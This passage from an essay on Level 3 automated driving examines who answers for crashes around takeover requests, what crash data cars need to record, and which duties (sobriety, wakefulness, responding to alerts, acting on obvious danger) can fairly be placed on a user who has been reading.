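Ten seconds is still an arbitrary figure, and demanding scenes may need more. Widen and Koopman themselves ask in JURIST what should happen if the car puts its user in an "untenable or unrecoverable position" before it requests a takeover. However, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) warns that overly generous warnings can encourage complacency. After a crash, the maker could argue that the user had plenty of time and wasted it, while the user could argue that months of generous warnings had taught her not to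 hurry.

### One crash at four moments

Suppose the commuter's car is travelling at 95 km/h towards a van that has broken down in its lane. An attentive driver would see the van and stop, but the system never detects it. The commuter is reading and doesn't touch the controls. The car hits the van and injures the van's driver, who claims compensation.

In one version of the crash, the system issues no request to intervene. In the other three, it issues one because the lane markings are fading, and the car hits the van 3 seconds later (with the van 79 metres ahead when the alert begins), 9 seconds later (238 metres) or 14 seconds later (about 340 metres). In the 14-second version, the system starts its stopping manoeuvre ten seconds after the alert begins, braking at 4 metres per second squared, and the car hits the van at about 37 km/h.

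The table compares three rules for deciding whether the commuter has to answer for the crash.

| When the car hits the van | The human always answers | Fixed ten-second grace period | Widen and Koopman's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No request** | The commuter | Not the commuter | The maker, though the commuter may share the fault if she should have known to intervene |
| **3 seconds after a request** | The commuter | Not the commuter | The maker |
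| **9 seconds after a request** | The commuter | Not the commuter | The maker |
| **14 seconds after a request** | The commuter | The commuter | The commuter, if a reasonable person would have taken over by then; the maker may share the fault |

If the human user is always liable, the van's driver knows whom to sue, and that person is usually insured. But a user who was reading and got no warning is then as liable as one who ignored an alarm for 14 seconds. The rule also gives the maker no financial reason to improve its sensors or warn users sooner.

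The fixed grace period treats the commuter more fairly in the first three versions, in which she could not realistically have prevented the crash. On the illustrative timings used earlier for a takeover after reading, she would have been putting her book down at three seconds and only just starting to brake at nine. But the rule leaves open who answers in her place. The van's driver might have to prove that the software was defective, and could receive no compensation if doing so was too expensive.

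Widen and Koopman's rules fill that gap. An attentive human would have braked for a stationary van in plain view, and the system didn't, so under them the computer driver was negligent and the maker has to pay.

At 14 seconds, the commuter's failure to respond affected the outcome, because the car would have stopped about 50 metres short of the van if she had begun to brake hard at nine seconds. She ignored an alarm she could have acted on, so she should bear at least part of the responsibility under any sensible rule.

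Suppose instead that she put the book down at once but had trouble making sense of the scene, and didn't brake hard until 13 seconds. She would have hit the van at about 21 km/h. Under the fixed rule, she answers for this crash too, because she was three seconds late. Under Widen and Koopman's rules, the duty of care has passed to her, but the van's driver still has to show that she breached it. A jury could decide that a careful person would have needed 13 seconds, or that the maker should carry most of the fault because its system had failed to detect the van for more than 300 metres.

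The fixed grace period is less suited to a sleeping user. If the commuter had dozed off and the car had hit the van nine seconds after the request, it would protect her just as it would if she had been reading. Under Widen and Koopman's rules, the result would depend on the monitoring system. If the system had warned her 12 seconds before the request and she had slept through the warning, her ten seconds would have run out before the request began, and she would have had the duty of care for 11 seconds when the car hit the van. If the camera had failed to detect her closed eyes, she would still have been within the safe harbour, and the maker would have to explain why its monitoring failed.

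All of this concerns compensation. To get the same results in criminal law, a legislature would have to write them into the criminal statutes, and it would probably require proof of something worse than ordinary carelessness before a court could imprison anyone.

### What the car has to record

If the human is always responsible for a crash, the court barely needs the car's data. It has to know who was in the driver's seat, and a witness can usually tell it that.

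Applying a fixed grace period requires a record of whether the system was on, when the takeover request began, when the user took over and when the car hit something. German law already requires Level 3 cars to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system requests a takeover or a technical fault occurs. An ordinary American crash recorder has traditionally saved only the last five seconds before an impact, so it could miss the start of a request made nine seconds before the impact.

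UN Regulation 157 originally allowed each timestamp in the car's recorder to be wrong by up to one second in either direction. In the worst case, an impact nine seconds after the request could be recorded as eleven seconds after it, and the commuter would lose her protection because of a timing error. Errors that large should be rare, since both timestamps usually come from the same clock, but a rule with a sharp time limit needs more precise timestamps.

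A court applying Widen and Koopman's rules needs all of that and much more. To compare the computer with a careful human, it has to know what the road looked like, what the sensors detected, and how the car responded. To judge the commuter, it needs records of the monitoring system's warnings and her steering and pedal inputs and, ideally, a video of where she was looking.

It also helps to know what the car was displaying, in case the driver made what Bazilinskyy calls a "mode error". A log may show that the system had switched off, even though the dashboard gave the driver good reason to think it was still steering.

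The record also has to cover the seconds before the crash. If the commuter takes over at nine seconds and crashes at 14, a log of who was driving at impact will show only her. In his testimony, Koopman proposes requiring companies to collect data on serious crashes, among other events, whenever a computer driver was active in the previous 30 seconds. That window would cover all four versions of the crash.

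NAMIC, an American insurers' association, expects that it will be far harder to establish what happened in a crash when a human and a system can both drive the car. The company with the best data may also be the defendant. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* struggled to get the car's crash data from Tesla, and an outside expert eventually recovered it from the car's computer. Koopman wants much tighter limits on what companies may black out in their crash reports. Parts of a fuller record might hurt the user's case, since the cabin video that proves she was awake could also show her turning a page at 12 seconds.

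## Which duties a Level 3 user should bear

Lawmakers can give a Level 3 user almost any duty, but a duty she can't perform assigns blame without making anyone safer. The main views on her duties differ on how much of the work the system can't handle can fairly be left to someone who has been reading while the car drove itself.

### Four views of the user's job

The strictest view, which Shenzhen's regulation adopts, is that the user keeps all of a driver's duties, including watching the road. An American court could reach a similar result under existing law, though Widen and Koopman point out in JURIST that carmakers would struggle to sell a Level 3 car on those terms.

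The best argument for this view is that a user who watches alongside the system can catch dangers it misses. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) imagine automated cars that cut accidents by 15%, and a duty to intervene that cuts deaths by another 15%. They argue that with numbers like these, users would seem to have a moral obligation to look out for failures, at least where they could reasonably foresee the danger and react in time. They were writing about fully autonomous cars, but the argument applies equally well to Level 3.

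The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission hold that a Level 3 user need only stay fit to drive and respond to requests to intervene. In their view, people either pay attention or they don't. The Commissions had "grave reservations" about requiring the user to react to anything else. Lawmakers might base such exceptions on what the system can't do rather than on what a distracted person can do, and manufacturers could then blame the user for the system's failures.

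Others would also require the user to act on obvious danger. SAE International expects her to do so when a tyre bursts, and German law requires it when "obvious circumstances" show that she has to drive. France also requires Level 3 users to obey traffic officers and make way for emergency vehicles, and in 2021 Australia's National Transport Commission recommended that users stay vigilant for emergency vehicles and mechanical failures. Supporters can argue that a system may fail without detecting the failure, and that someone who sees the danger and could easily prevent it shouldn't be able to say it wasn't her job. Widen and Koopman, who favour such a duty, would also limit when the user's fault counts, so that manufacturers can't use it to avoid liability.

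The remaining view is that no safety-critical duty should rest on the user, so carmakers should go straight to Level 4. Eckert and Roy covered the dispute for Reuters in February, and Claims Journal republished their report as *Carmakers Push Toward ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability* (2026). Bryant Walker Smith told them that a Level 3 system has to detect that it needs a human, warn her, and keep driving until she takes over. He said this would take at least 6 seconds, and probably much more, while the car travelled the length of multiple football fields. He thought it made more sense to offer Level 4 in enough conditions for people to find it useful. John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, said that the carmakers and customers who had tried Level 3 were finding that its benefits didn't justify the effort.

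Neither man was talking about fairness in these remarks. Smith's point was about engineering and regulation, and Krafcik's was about value for money. The Eno Center for Transportation (2017), an American think tank, came closer. It argued that people will inevitably trust a system that performs well, and that it may not be fair to expect them to take over safely when the system passes them the "hot potato". (It also assumed that Level 3 users have to watch the road, which they don't.)

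Ford disagrees with the sceptics. Doug Field, who runs its electric vehicle and digital work, told Reuters that eyes-off driving could start saving customers time immediately, at an affordable price. But a McKinsey industry survey estimated that developing a Level 3 highway system could cost up to $1.5 billion, roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system that also works on city streets.

Makers that give up on Level 3 may return to Level 2 instead of moving on to Level 4. BMW and Mercedes have done so for now, so their customers have to supervise the car again, which demands more of them than standing ready to take over would.

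### From ability to duty

The main argument against making a Level 3 user watch the road is short.

1. A duty is fair only if an ordinary person can perform it.
2. A system that invites people to look away removes their ability to watch.
3. So a duty to watch is unfair at Level 3.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin defend something like the first premise. They argue that if the state holds a user responsible for letting someone die through inattention, it tells the public that she could have prevented the death. If she never had a real chance to prevent it, that claim is false, and they call it a form of defamation.

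The law often makes people pay for harm they couldn't have prevented, as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept. They consider a scheme in which all users of automated cars share the cost of accidents through something like a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all take part in an activity that puts others at risk. But paying into such a scheme doesn't imply that a user was careless. The duties at issue here are those whose breach does imply fault, and for these the premise that people are responsible only for harm they could have prevented is sound.

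Many people seem to blame drivers even for crashes they couldn't reasonably have avoided. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that its 250 participants tended to do this, and that some pointed to the car's manual. Four in five of them rarely or never drove with partial automation, so their views may change with experience. A manual can show what the maker asked of the driver, but not whether anybody could do it. The finding is more useful for predicting how a jury might react than for deciding what is fair.

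The second premise is false if taken literally, because the commuter could put her book away and watch the road. But she can't watch the road while accepting the maker's invitation to read. A duty to watch therefore either cancels the invitation, so the car is no longer Level 3 in any useful sense, or leaves her with a duty and an invitation that she can't act on at the same time.

Even if she put the book away, she would find it hard to keep watching. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite German figures for 2005 to 2009, when cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres. At that rate, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would go almost a century between such accidents. They doubt that many people could stay alert for an even rarer event with nothing else to do.

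That point also implies that a duty to watch is unfair to a driver using a very good Level 2 system, a conclusion that supporters of the argument may not want. But this is a reason to worry about Level 2, not to bring the same problem to Level 3.

The commissions' claim that people either pay attention or don't is also slightly oversimplified. *A human factors perspective* (Gerber, Schroeter and Ho, 2023) describes keeping the Level 3 user aware of the driving situation as a challenge for the field, which suggests that partial awareness is possible. A user may well notice a good deal in her peripheral vision, but she won't notice it reliably enough to bear a duty to watch.

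### Two replies on behalf of a duty to watch

Defenders of a stricter duty can reply that the user chose to switch the system on and benefits from it, so she should accept the burden that comes with it. This argument supports asking her to stay sober, learn what the alerts mean and help pay for accidents. But agreeing to a duty doesn't make her able to carry it out, and her agreement doesn't make other drivers any safer. The maker also chose to sell her the system on the promise that she could look away from the road.

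The other reply is that the user is sometimes best placed to notice a failure. She can smell burning or feel an unfamiliar vibration, and the car may have no sensor for either. This is true, but she notices these things without looking for them, so they support a duty to act on what she has noticed. The argument from ability is compatible with that duty, because reading interferes mostly with noticing a failure rather than with acting on it.

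The fairest arrangement probably combines the commissions' view with a small part of SAE International's. Regulators should approve a system only if it is safe without any unprompted help from the user, as the commissions recommend. Separately, a user who realises that something is plainly wrong should respond if she can do so safely. Because regulators would not count this help when deciding whether to approve the system, the maker could not use her duty to cover a gap in it.

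Requiring a user to act on what she sees gives her a slight reason not to look up, since she can't breach the duty if she never looks. The duty therefore has to be narrow enough that an ordinary glance at the road carries little legal risk. Her wish to avoid a crash should then outweigh any remaining reason not to look.

### Before switching on

A user about to switch on the system is still driving. She is paying attention to the car and can choose to wait, so duties at this stage are easy to justify. Before setting off, she should check the tyres, the lights and the load, and consider whether she is fit to drive.

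In the English case *R v Crossman*, a driver set off with a badly secured load on his trailer. The load fell off and killed a pedestrian, and the court found him guilty of causing death by reckless driving. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought that a user who did the same before switching on an automated system should face similar penalties. They proposed a separate offence because they also wanted to tell users clearly that nobody could prosecute them for dangerous driving while the system drove. The test would be whether the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user.

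A Level 3 user can see a loose load, but can't judge how low sun affects a camera. The system therefore has to check its own operating conditions, and it should alert the user to problems they can fix, such as a dirty sensor.

### Awake, sober and in the seat

Staying sober is the easiest duty to defend, because the user only has to make a decision before the trip. The commissions recommended applying the existing offences of unfit and unqualified driving to users, and 59 of the 71 people and organisations that answered this question agreed. The duty makes the car less useful, since it can't take a drunk user home from the pub. The commissions also foresaw that a group of drunk friends might all sit in the passenger seats so that none of them would be responsible, and proposed an offence to cover that.

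Staying awake is harder, because people don't choose the moment they fall asleep, and sitting in a car that drives itself can easily make them drowsy. A user can usually notice that she is getting sleepy and take a break, and the commissions would require her to do so. They would also make sleeping an offence, and they say that a user has to keep track of her own drowsiness even if the car monitors it too.

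In return, the maker has to supply monitoring that detects sleepiness early enough for a warning to help, and has to tell the user what she may do. The Association of British Insurers and the research centre Thatcham wanted a specific list of permitted activities, and the commissions agreed that separate lists from every maker would confuse people. They suggested putting guidance in the Highway Code, but in a 2019 poll a third of motorists said they hadn't read the Code since their driving test, so the car itself should tell the user what is permitted.

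The commissions would keep the ban on handheld phones until there is more evidence on how users respond. Some people they consulted also worried that an airbag could drive a tablet into the person whose lap it is on.

### Answering a request

A duty to answer a takeover request assumes that the user can perceive the alert and has time to understand what is happening on the road, and both depend on the car's manufacturer.

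About one person in six has some hearing loss, and Britain allows deaf people to drive cars. The commissions therefore want every alert to include something the user can feel, such as a vibration. Otherwise, fewer people could use an automated car than an ordinary one.

They declined to say how long the warning should last, because the evidence was too uncertain. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, suggested to them that makers should base it on what users typically do while the system drives. This seems right. If a maker lets people watch films, it should have to show that people watching films can take over in the time it gives them.

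The commissions also proposed that makers disclose how often they expect users not to respond. They rejected a rule that the car must always stop clear of traffic if the user fails to respond. Some British motorways have no hard shoulder, so such a rule would hold the system to a higher standard than a human driver.

A Level 3 user should have a duty to start responding to a takeover request at once, and to take over once she understands the scene. A duty to get her hands on the wheel as fast as possible would encourage her to grab it while startled, before she understands the scene.

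### When something on the car breaks

Anyone awake would feel the burst tyre in SAE International's example but might not handle it safely, which weakens the case for a duty to act without a request. The commissions pointed out that attentive drivers often respond wrongly, typically by braking hard, and that 612 people died in American crashes involving blow-outs in 2019, though that figure doesn't show how many drivers coped. They expected someone who had been reading to do worse, and thought the system was better placed to keep the car under control.

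The commissions' argument is more convincing on this point. The maker should supply a system that holds the car steady after a blow-out, slows down and then alerts the user. The user's duty is to put her book down when she feels the blow-out and get ready to take over, but not to grab the wheel unless the system is clearly failing to control the car.

The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which represents the British car industry, raised a different case with the commissions, that of a small fire inside the car. The system may still be able to drive properly during such a fire. The commissions agreed that people in the car should respond, and saw no conflict with their rule, because dealing with a fire isn't part of the driving task.

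### Driving carefully after the takeover

Once the user has taken over, she is a driver again and owes ordinary care. It is harder to say what to expect of her in the first few seconds.

The commissions give the example of an automated car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street. When the user takes over, she is the one driving illegally. The commissions first proposed to excuse her only if a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". The Bar Council, which represents barristers, objected that this was too harsh, because even good drivers don't drive equally well at all times. The threat of prosecution is also unlikely to make users react better in an emergency. As another respondent, Connected Places Catapult, observed, someone who looks up to see a collision coming may do her best and still drive worse than a person who had been paying attention.

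The commissions changed their minds and proposed a more forgiving test, much like the one now in the British Act, that takes the user's circumstances into account. A group of personal injury lawyers gave a practical reason for such a defence: users shouldn't be afraid to correct the system's mistakes.

The commissions didn't say how long the allowance lasts. It should shrink as the user gets her bearings, so that a clumsy lane change is easier to excuse five seconds after the takeover than five minutes after. The maker has to ensure that someone who has just taken over can drive the car in the situation it hands her. She can if the car is slowing in a straight line, but probably not if it is halfway through a lane change.

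### Five hard cases

The table shows whether each view would find the user at fault.

| | She keeps all a driver's duties | She stays fit and answers requests | She also acts on obvious danger | She has no safety-critical duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoke ahead, no request** | Yes, if a watchful driver would have seen it | No | Yes, if it was obvious to someone reading | No |
| **Siren, unheard through headphones** | Yes | No | Probably, under the French rule | No |
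| **Dozes off and misses a request** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Sudden illness** | Only if she could have foreseen it | Only if she could have foreseen it | Only if she could have foreseen it | No |
| **Overrides a correct manoeuvre** | Yes, if careless | Yes, if careless for someone who has just looked up | The same, though the rule also urges her to intervene | Perhaps, but the car should have made it harder |

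Suppose that smoke from a burning lorry is drifting across the motorway and the system drives towards it without alerting the commuter. If she is reading and doesn't notice, she has done nothing wrong, and the maker has to explain why its system didn't recognise the limit of its operating conditions. If she sees the smoke and goes back to reading, she deserves some blame, though it is less clear what she should do instead. Taking the wheel at 130 km/h without knowing what is behind her could be worse than leaving the system on. A duty to act on what she has seen would be much easier to perform if the maker gave her a control that tells the system to slow down and stop safely, like the emergency lever that SAE International describes for cars without a steering wheel.

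A duty to listen for sirens is harder to justify. The commissions object that a French user may be deaf or listening to loud music. A deaf user can't have a duty to hear, so if deaf people may use the car, its safety can't depend on anybody hearing a siren. A hearing user who puts on headphones is comparable to a drunk driver only if she already had a duty to listen, and she had none if the maker and the law both let her wear them. The maker should supply a system that detects the ambulance and, if she needs to help, alerts her by vibrating her seat, which she will feel however loud her music is. If she does hear the siren and sees that her car is blocking the ambulance, she should help it get past.

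The user who dozes off has the weakest excuse, provided that she felt sleepy first. In a Scottish case, a conventional driver who fell asleep and had no medical condition was guilty of dangerous driving. The Level 3 user is similarly at fault for carrying on when she should have stopped to rest. But she shouldn't have to answer for everything that happens while she sleeps. If the system hits a cyclist without ever issuing a takeover request, she would not have prevented the collision by being awake and reading.

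Sudden illness excuses almost any user who fails to take over, because she didn't cause the inability. English law usually reaches this result by an odd route. The commissions describe two diabetic defendants. One had low blood sugar because he took insulin and didn't eat, and could plead automatism, meaning that he wasn't in control of what he did. The other had high blood sugar because he hadn't taken his insulin, and had to plead insanity. The commissions proposed a specific defence for Scotland, which would cover a user who can't take over because of a sudden medical condition that she neither caused nor could reasonably have anticipated, so someone who had already had chest pains for hours might not qualify.

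Those who want to skip Level 3 are most clearly right about the engineering when the user is unconscious, because no duty, however strict, can make an unconscious person respond. The maker has to design the car on the assumption that a user will someday fail to respond to a takeover request.

In the last case, the system brakes for a pedestrian whom the commuter can't see. She looks up, thinks the car is stopping for nothing and presses the accelerator. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin warn that as automated cars improve, interventions like this might cause more accidents than they prevent. If she was merely impatient, she is at fault, since she overruled the system without checking why it was braking. A reasonable person, however, might swerve because a shadow looked just like a child.

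A Level 3 user may take over by accident, for instance by knocking the wheel with an elbow. The commissions want safeguards against this, such as a minimum force needed on the wheel to take over. Makers can't set that force very high, because the user may need to override the system quickly when it is wrong.

A strict duty to intervene makes this case worse. If she could be blamed both for failing to act on a danger she had half understood and for acting on one that turned out not to exist, she would risk blame whatever she did in the second or two after looking up. She should be held responsible for intervening only if it was careless given what she could see, and for doing nothing only if she had understood the danger and had a safe way to respond.
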